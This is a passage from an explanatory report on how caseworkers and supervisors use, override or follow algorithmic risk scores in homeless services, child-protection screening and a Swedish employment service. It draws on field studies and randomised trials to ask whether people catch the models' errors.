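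The county expected about 5 percent of clients to lack enough data for an AHA score. Among the single adults whom Cheng and colleagues studied after the launch, 18 percent took the Alt-AHA questionnaire (399 assessments). Their AHA and Alt-AHA scores were uncorrelated (−0.02), and clients with AHA scores of 1 to 3 typically scored higher on the questionnaire. A higher questionnaire score could reflect need that was absent from the records, but it is weak evidence that the AHA was wrong, because taking the higher of two scores raises the result even if both are random. Two unrelated random scores from 1 to 10 average 5.5 each, but the higher of them averages about 7.2.

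### Who benefited from the second score

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether the AHA had narrowed the gap between Black and white clients. They analysed 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about a third of them from after the launch. They counted a client as served if a housing programme enrolled them, which does not guarantee a home. (One of the researchers had led the AHA's development, and another had been an intern at the department.)

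| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score before launch (1–16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score after launch (1–10) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolled, before launch | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after launch | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Took Alt-AHA | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Alt-AHA score set their priority | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Average quality indicator after launch (0–1) | 0.91 | 0.82 |

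White clients no longer had higher scores on the main assessment, but they were still more likely to get a place. The gap in enrolment was 3.1 percentage points before the launch and 3.8 afterwards.

Much of the remaining gap came from the questionnaire. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to take it. Among those who took it, white clients were also about twice as likely to enrol, at 30.0 percent compared with 15.4 percent. The implied enrolment rates for everyone else were close, at roughly 21 percent for white clients and 20 percent for Black clients.

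This doesn't show that workers favoured white clients, whose county records were less complete, which is one of the conditions that require the questionnaire. Workers' most common reasons for using it with white clients were that they did not live consistently in the county, had a poor quality indicator or had made little use of services. White clients were also more likely to be chronically homeless, which affects eligibility. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the racial gap among people who took the questionnaire was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated gap shrank by only about a sixth, and the sample was too small to be conclusive. The pandemic also changed housing policy during these years.

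Black clients had longer records, so they were less likely to get a second assessment, which could only help them. An override can therefore bring back a disparity that the model removed, even if every worker follows the rules.

The study did not test whether the overrides corrected errors. One test would be to follow people with a low AHA score and a high Alt-AHA score who received no housing, and count how many went to hospital or jail. Without such a comparison, the effect of the questionnaire on accuracy is unknown.

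### What people could criticise

The most detailed criticisms of the tool come from Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*. They didn't name the county or the tool, but the tool's inputs, outcomes and scoring match those of the AHA. They interviewed four county workers, five staff of non-profit service providers and 12 people who were or had been homeless.

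Each participant worked through eight short comic strips about choices in building and running the tool, such as which outcomes to predict. Each strip ended in a blank panel, and the participant suggested what should happen next before seeing what the county had done. Participants also saw anonymous comments from the other groups. The sessions lasted 108 minutes on average and required no knowledge of statistics.

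Some homeless participants rejected any ranking because they considered housing a right. One asked what more the county needed to hear to accept that she was "important enough to live somewhere". Another thought the chosen outcomes favoured people who caused trouble for others over people who suffered quietly. He had once gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times, so his records may understate how ill he was.

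The service providers focused on what the records measured. One suspected that hospital and jail stays reflected costs to public agencies more than harm to people. Another worried most about people who ate from rubbish bins and slept beside busy roads but never entered a psychiatric hospital. One provider wanted the model to consider race, while several homeless participants wanted it to ignore race.

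Four county outreach workers who used the tool every day described scores that looked wrong. One had a client with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. Another pointed out that someone who stops making weekly emergency visits and moves into a tent is probably getting sicker. Their supervisor had passed on the developers' advice not to ask "what's in the sausage", and one worker said that staff were "really not supposed to" run the questionnaire just because they disagreed with a score. The worker had to make a special request for the man with schizophrenia. Four workers cannot represent a whole department, but their account suggests the override is harder to use than the published rules imply.

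### A bad target or a bad prediction

The model may have given that man a 3 because it lacked records of his illness and so underestimated his chance of going to hospital or jail. Or he may avoid hospitals and the police, in which case the model was right that his chance was low, but the county was predicting the wrong thing, because he was still in great danger.

The worker could not tell from the score which explanation was correct, and may have been right to push for him either way. But the remedies differ. The questionnaire can supply missing facts, but it won't help much if the target is wrong, because the developers fitted it to the same three outcomes. A special request can help one man whose worker knows him well, but other people who avoid services will still rank too low unless the county changes the target.

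Participants could object to the target because they knew how homeless people live. The developers had made a similar point, that people without transport may be less likely to reach an emergency room however ill they are. They also found some support for their choice of target. People in the top tenth of scores were about twice as likely as others to die within a year, although the developers had not trained the model to predict deaths. The score therefore captures some danger, but it can still miss people whose illness is never recorded.

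Finding an error in one case is harder. A score of 3 for a visibly ill man stands out, but a score of 9 that should have been a 5 probably won't, because the client has no reason to complain. Participants also could not have seen that the model gave too much weight to an old arrest.

Even a client's outcome may not reveal a mistake. In the county's latest figures, 46 percent of people who score 10, the top score, make at least four emergency visits in the next year, compared with 24 percent of everyone assessed. Since more than half of the people with the top score make fewer than four visits, one client who stays away from the emergency room is not proof of a mistake.

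Showing workers the model's weights would help only partly. Moon and Guha (2024), in *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research*, reviewed 57 papers and warned that even easily explained statistical models follow average patterns and can misjudge unusual people. A worker might understand how a score was calculated and still not know whether the client was an exception.

### Between the score and the client

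After the model has ranked clients, frontline workers still affect who gets housing. The county takes clients off the waiting list if staff cannot reach them for 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. When a place becomes available, someone has to find the client, who may be in hospital or jail. A persistent worker can therefore help a client as much as a higher score would, without overriding the model.

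Pelle Tracey studied a similar system in Philadelphia for a doctoral ethnography, closely observing people in their everyday setting. *Intermediation*, by Tracey and Patricia Garcia, examines how frontline workers put prioritisation algorithms into practice. *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) draws on that work to argue for keeping people involved. *After automation* (Tracey and Garcia, 2024) goes further, arguing that the harms these algorithms cause call for a reparative approach. Fieldwork of this kind can show what workers do with a score, but not how often their interventions improve on it.

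### The 2025 update

The model that Cheng and Kuo studied is no longer in use. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* dates the latest update to August 2025. The new version adds a fourth outcome, any use of a shelter or contact with street outreach within a year, which makes up half of the score.

The county changed the model because the score it had been using to allocate housing hardly distinguished the people most likely to remain homeless, which supports the critics of the old target. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), a report on the update, compares how well the two versions rank people by their risk of further homelessness. When one client returned to homelessness and another did not, the old version ranked the first client higher about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50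 percent by chance. The new version does so 68 percent of the time.

An outside auditor, Eticas, had considered this weakness in 2020 and rated the risk as low. Eticas also recommended rebuilding the model at least once a year, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020). The county updated the model that November and then not again for almost five years.

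The new target changed who had priority for housing. Among single adults with a score of 10, the share of women fell from 30 to 23 percent because men had a higher risk of further homelessness. The target may be too broad, since it counts a single night in a shelter. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* finds that most shelter residents leave on their own within weeks, and that housing people with short expected shelter stays does less to reduce homelessness.

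The new model is also harder to inspect. The old one multiplied each fact by a weight and combined the results, so an analyst with the weights could have recalculated a score. The new one averages many decision trees. It is also unclear to outsiders whether the new model uses race. The report on the update lists race among the variables considered, but the county says in its FAQ that the model does not use it.

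The county now has automated checks that hold back unusual scores until a person reviews them. These checks could catch a sudden fault in the data, but they would miss a model that consistently gave a fact the wrong weight, because its scores would look normal.

The questionnaire is still based on the three original outcomes, and it correctly ranks people by their risk of further homelessness only about 55 percent of the time. Under the rule that Cheng and colleagues describe, the higher of the two scores applies, so a worker who uses the questionnaire to challenge a low score may replace a fairly informative estimate of that risk with one that is little better than chance.

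## Allegheny County: hotline workers shown wrong risk scores

Since August 2016, Allegheny County's child-protection hotline has used risk scores from a machine-learning model to help decide which families to investigate. Until February 2019, a software fault made many of the scores wrong, and the staff did not know. Researchers later recomputed the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. This is the closest available case to a natural experiment on whether people in a public agency catch a machine-learning model's errors.

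### The Family Screening Tool

Teachers, relatives and others call the hotline about children who may be at risk. State law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse, but staff have discretion over most other reports, which mainly concern neglect. A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in county records and writes a report before running the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which produces a risk score. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

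The first version of the AFST combined two predictive models, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). One estimated the chance that a judge would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if the county did not investigate. The tool used more than 100 facts for each child, and each model gave a score from 1 to 20. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If one child scored 9 and 12 on the two models and her brother scored 6 and 16, the screen showed 16.

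A placement score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory" flag. Staff could then decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

The county wanted help because its staff struggled to make sense of so many records. Before the AFST, they declined to investigate one in four of the children the model would have flagged. They investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 percent of those led to a placement within two years. The tool's second version, introduced in late 2018, dropped the model that predicted new reports. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool as still in use.

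### Zeros from the database

The AFST drew its facts live from county databases, and some of the queries wrongly returned zero. The tool could therefore score a family with several earlier reports as if the family had none. Screeners could still read the correct records in the database. A few facts also changed for ordinary reasons, such as when staff later identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

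In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reran the model with corrected data. Each report then had two scores, the one staff saw at the time and the one they should have seen. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, reports with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their recomputed scores.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova extended their analysis in a follow-up with nearly the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022). Its counts show how the fault affected scores and flags in 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 on which staff had discretion.

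| | Displayed score too high | Displayed score right | Displayed score too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, correctly | 2,506 | 1,730 | 3,820 |
| Flag shown by mistake | 33 | 7 | 1 |
| Flag missing by mistake | 53 | 223 | 1,682 |
| Flag shown correctly | 60 | 498 | 333 |

The displayed score was exactly right for only 22 percent of reports. It was too low for 53 percent and too high for 24 percent. Most of these errors were small, but they had a large effect on the flags. Of the 2,849 reports that should have carried a flag, 69 percent did not. (A flag could be missing even when the displayed score was right, because that score could come from the model that predicted new reports.)

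### Scores that were too low

Staff investigated many of the families whose risk the AFST had understated. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Among reports that deserved a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

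The investigations suggest these were sensible choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15 percent of the rest. A different caseworker investigates without seeing the score.

The follow-up used a statistical model for a stricter comparison of reports with the same recomputed score, adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the screener. The odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. Successful checking cannot fully explain this, since a score that is too low gives nobody an extra reason to investigate.

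The likely explanation is that the fault was not random. A false zero changes a score only when the true count is above zero, so it would have lowered scores most for families with long histories. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the facts of the case. Once investigated, families with understated scores also had nearly three times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened. Staff did avoid errors of omission, but differences between the families explain part of the difference in staff decisions.

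Staff who ignored the AFST would also have passed this test, because even before its launch, staff investigated more often when the recomputed score was higher. But their decisions changed when the tool arrived. The share of reports they investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the rest. No comparable shift occurred between 2015 and early 2016, before the launch.

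Oddly, the 77 percent rate was the same whether or not the flag appeared. The displayed scores for most of these reports were still fairly high, which may have been enough of a warning. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the AFST led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool could have improved decisions even when its score was wrong.

Staff using the AFST seem to have done better than staff alone. The share of investigations that led to services or reopened a case rose from 25 to 33 percent, while the overall rate of investigation fell slightly. But these figures don't show what happened to families the county did not investigate, and showing whether children were safer requires trials that measure their outcomes.

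### Scores that were too high

Staff were much less successful with scores that overstated the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, in most score ranges, staff investigated these reports about as often as reports correctly given the same score. For example, a family shown as a 13 that should have been a 9 was about as likely to be investigated as a family correctly scored 13.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same imbalance in 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations. An investigation was 12 percentage points more likely when the score was too low than when it was correct, but less than 4 points less likely when the score was too high. Staff may have found scores that were too high harder to spot, or they may have preferred making a needless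 visit to missing a child in danger.

The first explanation fits how the fault worked. When a score is too low because the model left out three earlier reports, the screener can see those reports in the file. But the only sign that a score is too high may be that the file contains nothing alarming, which is easier to overlook.

Mistaken flags are the clearest test of whether staff would resist a wrong instruction to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff investigated 57 percent of cases flagged by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all flagged cases. But the follow-up counts only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so the 57 percent figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the difference could easily be chance.

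The follow-up also found signs of automation bias. A mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by roughly two, or slightly more, compared with a correctly scored, unflagged report that had the same recomputed score. Families investigated after a mistaken flag also seemed less likely to need services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard of statistical significance, and the researchers describe only a slight tendency. Staff may have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still investigated more families than they would have without the flags.

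Judging by the recomputed scores, most of the flags that staff overrode were correct. Staff declined to investigate about 23 percent of the 891 correctly flagged reports, or roughly 205. Even if they had also overridden all 41 mistaken flags, five out of six overridden flags would have been correct.

By that standard, these overrides would have reduced accuracy. But the recomputed score is only the score the model would have produced with the right inputs. It predicts whether a court will remove a child within two years, whereas the screener must decide whether the current report warrants a visit. A family can correctly receive a high score even when the complaint is too trivial to need an investigation.

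### Racial disparities

Staff decisions produced a smaller racial gap in investigation rates than the AFST alone would have. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, staff with the tool investigated 62 percent of reports involving a Black child and 53 percent of other reports. Before the tool, the rates were 68 and 59 percent, also a gap of 9 points. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points.

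Staff narrowed the gap by giving weight to facts other than the score, not by following the AFST more closely for one group than for the other. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the research group GroupLens' summary of a related study, gives the example of a worker who said that a prison sentence ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

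Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault made displayed scores too high more often for white children than for Black children, so the gap under the AFST alone might have been even wider with correct scores.

A newer study credits the tool with narrowing the gap. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the AFST, reports involving Black children were 11 points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. Most of the gap remained when the researchers compared children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. The AFST reduced it by 3.3 points. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to design the tool.)

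A comparison with the algorithm alone helps to show what people contribute. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss a similar comparison as "purely theoretical", which is a fair description because the county never meant the AFST to work without people. The tool and the staff may each have moderated the other's biases. The reduction was also concentrated in high-risk reports, where the rules made an investigation the default. The flags may therefore have led staff to treat Black and white families more equally, though they may also have led to some needless investigations.

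### How screeners judged a score

Staff could correct errors without seeing inside the model because they had independent information. They had heard the caller's account, could ask the caller questions, and could read the records that the AFST had failed to retrieve. A screener who thought a family needed a visit could recommend one without knowing that the score was wrong, assuming that the AFST had missed something.

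The hotline workers also had time to form a view before they saw the score. A call and its report took 25 to 35 minutes on average, and the score came at the end. The students in Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, had to check their gauges while flying.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. In one case, the AFST gave a high score, apparently because it counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff knew this and overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child, so staff chose to investigate. They also discounted high scores that seemed to come from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

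Most of these workers knew very little about how the model worked. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers taught themselves by betting on the score before running the tool, or by leaving out a relative and running it again.

These experiments gave them a rough idea of the model, but some of their conclusions were wrong. Several thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score, but additional children lowered it. One supervisor watched a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Without an explanation, the supervisor could not tell from the numbers which score was right.

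These observations make De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation more plausible but do not prove it. The county had repaired the fault by then, and Kawakami and colleagues saw only 21 decisions or recommendations made with the tool. They also did not test whether the overrides were correct. For example, a screener who dismisses a fourth report as part of a custody dispute may be overlooking a child in danger.

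Some staff followed scores they did not believe. The county's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the flags, and some workers feared criticism for overriding too often. Staff also had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but then switched to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score that carried no flag. Staff can therefore agree with the AFST out of pressure or habit as well as trust.

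### What the fault did not test

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff had coped with the wrong scores only because they had learned the job before the AFST existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 screeners who had worked there before the launch with 16 who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff. When an unflagged score was too low, the chance of an investigation rose by 14 to 15 percentage points in all three groups, so experience from before the tool does not seem to have been essential.

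However, the newer permanent screeners followed the displayed score slightly more closely. They also shared an office with experienced colleagues and discussed puzzling cases with them, and supervisors made the final decisions. The results do not show how well a hotline would do once none of its staff had ever worked without the AFST.

The size of the errors also limits the findings. According to Fogliato and colleagues, scores were off by more than five points in only 10 percent of cases. If the correct score is 17 and the screen shows 15, both numbers indicate fairly high risk, so a sensible decision requires little correction. The results for larger errors are encouraging, but they come from fewer cases and mostly concern scores that were too low.

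A more serious limitation is that the fault corrupted only the model's inputs. Screeners could check those, but not the rule that turned them into a score. Given one child whom a court later placed outside the home and one whom it did not, the first version of the model scored the first child higher only about 70 percent of the time, even with the right inputs. The studies treat all scores recomputed from the right inputs as correct, so they cannot show whether staff noticed the model's ordinary mistakes.

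The fault also made the records more useful than usual for checking the score. While the queries were failing, a screener who read the file learned things that were missing from the AFST's inputs. Once the queries worked, the file and the score came largely from the same data, so the caller's account became the main source of independent information.

Checking the score against the records will not correct for bias in the records themselves. The county's data include publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, so a parent who pays for private treatment may leave a shorter record than an equally ill parent who cannot afford it. A screener who reads both files may judge the poorer family more dangerous, and the model may give that family a higher score. The recomputed score would contain the same bias, so the researchers would count the screener's decision as a success in their comparison.

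## Two randomised trials of risk scores in child protection

A randomised trial can show whether a risk score makes children safer, which the Allegheny studies cannot, because chance decides which families' scores the staff see. Researchers have reported benefits from two such trials, in Colorado and Northampton County. Staff in the two places seem to have used the scores differently. Colorado's teams investigated high-scoring families no more often than before, while Northampton's supervisors intervened more often with the children who scored highest.

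### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about six social workers reviewed the reports that had arrived since their last meeting and investigated about 30 percent of them. Families the county did not investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them.

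The tool was a machine-learning model that predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years. It used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, and gave a score from 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. It ranked pairs of children correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the first Allegheny model.

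The model did not use the current report. Teams heard the caller's account read aloud before anyone looked up the score, so they always had information independent of the score, and they knew what the model left out. Their training included the example of a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. It also covered a child with a long history whose current report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

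When a household first appeared in a report, a computer randomly assigned it to have its scores shown to teams or withheld. The household stayed in that group for any later reports. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

### Effects on children's health

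Grimon and Mills judged the results using statewide hospital records, which the model's designers had not used. They combined six counts for each child into a harm index: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries and diagnosed maltreatment. They began counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can lead to a doctor's visit.

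| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Injury visits per child | about 0.16 | −0.034 | −0.065 to −0.003 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | about 1.5% | −0.9 points | −1.4 to −0.4 |
| Any hospital visit | 41.2% | −0.5 points | −3.3 to 2.3 |
| Reported again | 61.2% | −1.8 points | −5.1 to 1.5 |
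| Removed from home | 3.5% | +0.3 points | −0.9 to 1.5 |

Injury visits fell by 21 percent, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent. An earlier version of the paper, based on 3,431 children, reported a 29 percent fall. The change in the harm index is about a ninth of the gap in the index between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and those it did not.

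The evidence for these benefits is promising but not conclusive. The injury result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (*p* = 0.068), and the harm index only just is (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the hospital outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, and the alternatives they tried gave *p*-values from 0.045 to 0.10. The most striking result, a 60 percent fall in extreme harm, was not registered in advance either. It concerns the worst-off 1 percent of children, only 47 in total, with roughly 31 in the group without the tool and 16 in the group with it.

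A coding error also disrupted the randomisation by overwriting some families' assignments. The attempted repair moved 80 children from the group without the tool to the group with it, and made larger groups of siblings with no recorded mother more likely to get the tool. Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose assignment they could not recover and adjusted for family size. The two groups then had similar recorded characteristics. When they made an extreme assumption about the 80 children who switched, the estimated benefit shrank slightly, to 0.041, and was no longer statistically significant.

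### How the tool could have helped

In an earlier draft, teams with the tool seemed to investigate slightly fewer of the families that it rated high-risk, even though the children fared better. Grimon and Mills have since traced this pattern to 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not use the tool. The pattern disappeared when they excluded those children from the analysis.

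Surprisingly, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, with or without the tool, although high scorers came to more harm. Part of the reason is that, under state law, the current allegation often determines whether to investigate. Investigators also already knew many high-scoring families, and had visited 30 percent of the children with the top score within the previous year.

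The tool seems to have changed which children the teams picked from among those with similar scores. Among children who were not investigated, those reviewed by teams with the tool later scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index (standard error 0.033) than those reviewed by teams without it. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children sent to them by teams with the tool, compared with 6 percent of those sent by teams without it. Investigators did not normally see the score, so the higher rate probably reflects better selection by the teams rather than a more suspicious search by investigators.

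Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and freed them to think about the new report. Teams with the tool mentioned siblings or custody in 63 percent of their notes, compared with 59 percent for teams without it. They used words that placed events in time, such as "new" or "prior", in 69 percent of notes, compared with 65 percent. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where teams noted uncertainty or talked for at least 15 minutes.

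This fits the explanation, but the changes in the notes are small. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any score reminded teams to consider the family's history. In that case, a wrong score might have helped nearly as much as a right one.

### Would the model have done better alone?

The county could not legally let the model decide which children to investigate, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They supposed that the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores and assumed, in the model's favour, that dropping the staff's other investigations would have harmed nobody. Even then, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps a child, children did slightly better with teams that had the tool than they would have with the model alone, although the difference could be due to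 chance.

They also considered a rule like Allegheny's that makes investigation the default above a certain score. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when teams lacked the tool and only 0.1 above it when they had it (*p* = 0.07 for the difference). Teams with the tool were already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit, so requiring them to visit the rest would have achieved little.

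The estimates for race are much less certain, because only 170 of the children were recorded as Black. Without the tool, teams were 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. The tool reduced this gap by an estimated 13 points (standard error 11), and the reduction was clearer among children with low risk scores. Following the model alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the staff did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of health disparities, but that result depended on a fault in how the statistical software ran the test. The corrected estimates still point towards narrower disparities but are also consistent with no change.

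### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial randomised whether they saw a risk score alongside the usual case records.

Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

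More placements do not by themselves show that children were safer, because a placement is the agency's own decision and a serious harm if it is unnecessary. The fall in later reports is better evidence, but some of it could result from the placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might report. Hospital records are less affected by this problem. In Colorado, where removals barely changed, repeat reports barely changed either.

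### Complementing the score or following it

Colorado's teams seem to have complemented the score, while Northampton's supervisors appear to have followed the highest scores. Both approaches can improve on unaided human decisions, but their risks differ when a score is wrong.

A supervisor who gives more weight to high scores gains the most from an accurate model but is the most exposed to its false alarms. If the model overstates the danger to a child, it may lead to an unnecessary placement. A team that decides mainly on the caller's account is less affected by a wrong score, but would gain less from a very accurate model. The teams could still make mistakes if the score misrepresented the family's history and led them to stop reading the file.

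The Colorado agency limited the data the model used, partly to remind workers that their expertise mattered. Grimon and Mills argue that giving a model more data is not always better when a person makes the decision. A model that could read the caller's account would probably predict more accurately, but the team would have less independent information to add. Group discussion may have helped too. Each team had to reach a unanimous decision, so a worker tempted to follow the score had to persuade colleagues who had heard the same report. But the trial did not compare teams with individuals, and its estimates were too imprecise to show whether team size mattered.

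### Studies that found little change

Other studies suggest that staff often make little use of a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams could see a score for only some of the reports. The meetings were part of another randomised trial, whose effects the researchers describe as unexpectedly modest.

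Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they tended to explain it away, saying that the model relied too heavily on history or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which workers changed a decision in response to a high score. They did not see workers resisting the tool on principle.

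Ignoring middling scores may be sensible, because they are weak evidence of whether a child needs a visit. Discounting scores because they conflict with the worker's own judgment is harder to defend. Advice can change a decision only when it differs from what the person would have done, so workers who dismiss it in those cases avoid its errors but also lose its benefits. Their objections were often true of the model in general but did not show that the particular score was wrong.

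*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a technical limitation in a large county in the western United States, where the system could show scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score seemed to reduce investigations of low-risk reports and to move some other cases to a less intrusive form of assessment. It had no clear effect on high-risk reports. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often.

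At the top of the range, staff showed one sign of following the display. Teams were more likely to open a formal investigation when a score fell just inside the "very high" band, shown in red, than when it fell just short and appeared in orange, even though the underlying risk was nearly the same.

These findings are less reliable than those of the trials. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, the reverse of what the estimated effect would suggest, and the two sessions received somewhat different cases. Haim and Vaithianathan describe in their abstract a comparison of how the gap between sessions changed after the launch, but they write in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible.

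The evidence from multiple counties is also mixed. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, used data from more than a million maltreatment investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, the tools had no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in poorer families may have increased. Those tools were used after the decision to investigate, so the results may not apply to hotline screening.

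### Evaluators and designers

Several of these evaluations have links to the people who build the tools. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado model at the Centre for Social Data Analytics and is first author of the methodology report in Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Grimon and Mills ran their trial within a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, but did not design the Colorado tool. The Centre supplied the scores and the record of which group each family was in, and Grimon and Mills thank it for support and feedback throughout.

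These links are a reason to want outsiders to replicate the results, but they do not explain the pattern of results. Vaithianathan co-wrote the study that found small, fading effects. Grimon and Mills registered their trial, used hospital data from outside the agency and reported errors that weakened their earlier claims. The Douglas County researchers, who had no part in building the tool there, did find the least sign that scores changed decisions, but they studied conversations rather than children's health.

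### Better results without better checking

Neither trial included deliberately wrong scores to test whether staff would catch them. An improvement in average outcomes doesn't show whether they would, because people can make better decisions overall while becoming worse at catching the model's errors.

In Skitka's flight simulator, the aid raised students' overall accuracy but made them worse on the events where it failed. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed that harm.

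The Colorado trial comes closest to testing overrides in its results for children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate. When teams had the tool, these children came to little more harm than average, so the teams seem to have chosen well. But the scores were not necessarily wrong, since about half of the children who score 20 will stay at home even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The teams may have recognised from the caller's account that a visit was unnecessary without detecting any error in the score. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the software fault gave researchers a record of which scores were wrong.

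Planting errors in live cases could endanger children, but researchers could alter some of the scores in closed cases and ask working teams to decide those cases again. Some of the altered scores would need to be too low. The benefits in Colorado appeared greatest among children in the top fifth of scores, so the trial offers little evidence on whether a team would notice a child in danger who had a low score.

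## Sweden: employment officers who depart from the algorithm

Officers at Sweden's public employment service can override an algorithm that recommends which unemployed people should get help finding work. Their overrides seem to have made the allocation worse, whereas staff in Allegheny County's hotline and the Colorado trial seemed to improve on the score. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, compared 130,705 decisions made by 892 officers in 2022 with those the algorithm would have made alone. The officers' changes moved help away from the people least likely to find work, and slightly fewer people had a full-time job six months later.

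### A recommendation without a score

People register online on the first day of unemployment and book a remote meeting with an officer, which takes place within two weeks. A machine-learning model predicts whether they will find work within six months without help. It uses 26 facts about each person, including age, education, country of birth, past unemployment and the median income of the neighbourhood, and produces a score from 0 to 1. In 2022 it recommended a programme for people who scored below 0.2, and the cut-off was higher for those who had been unemployed for many months.

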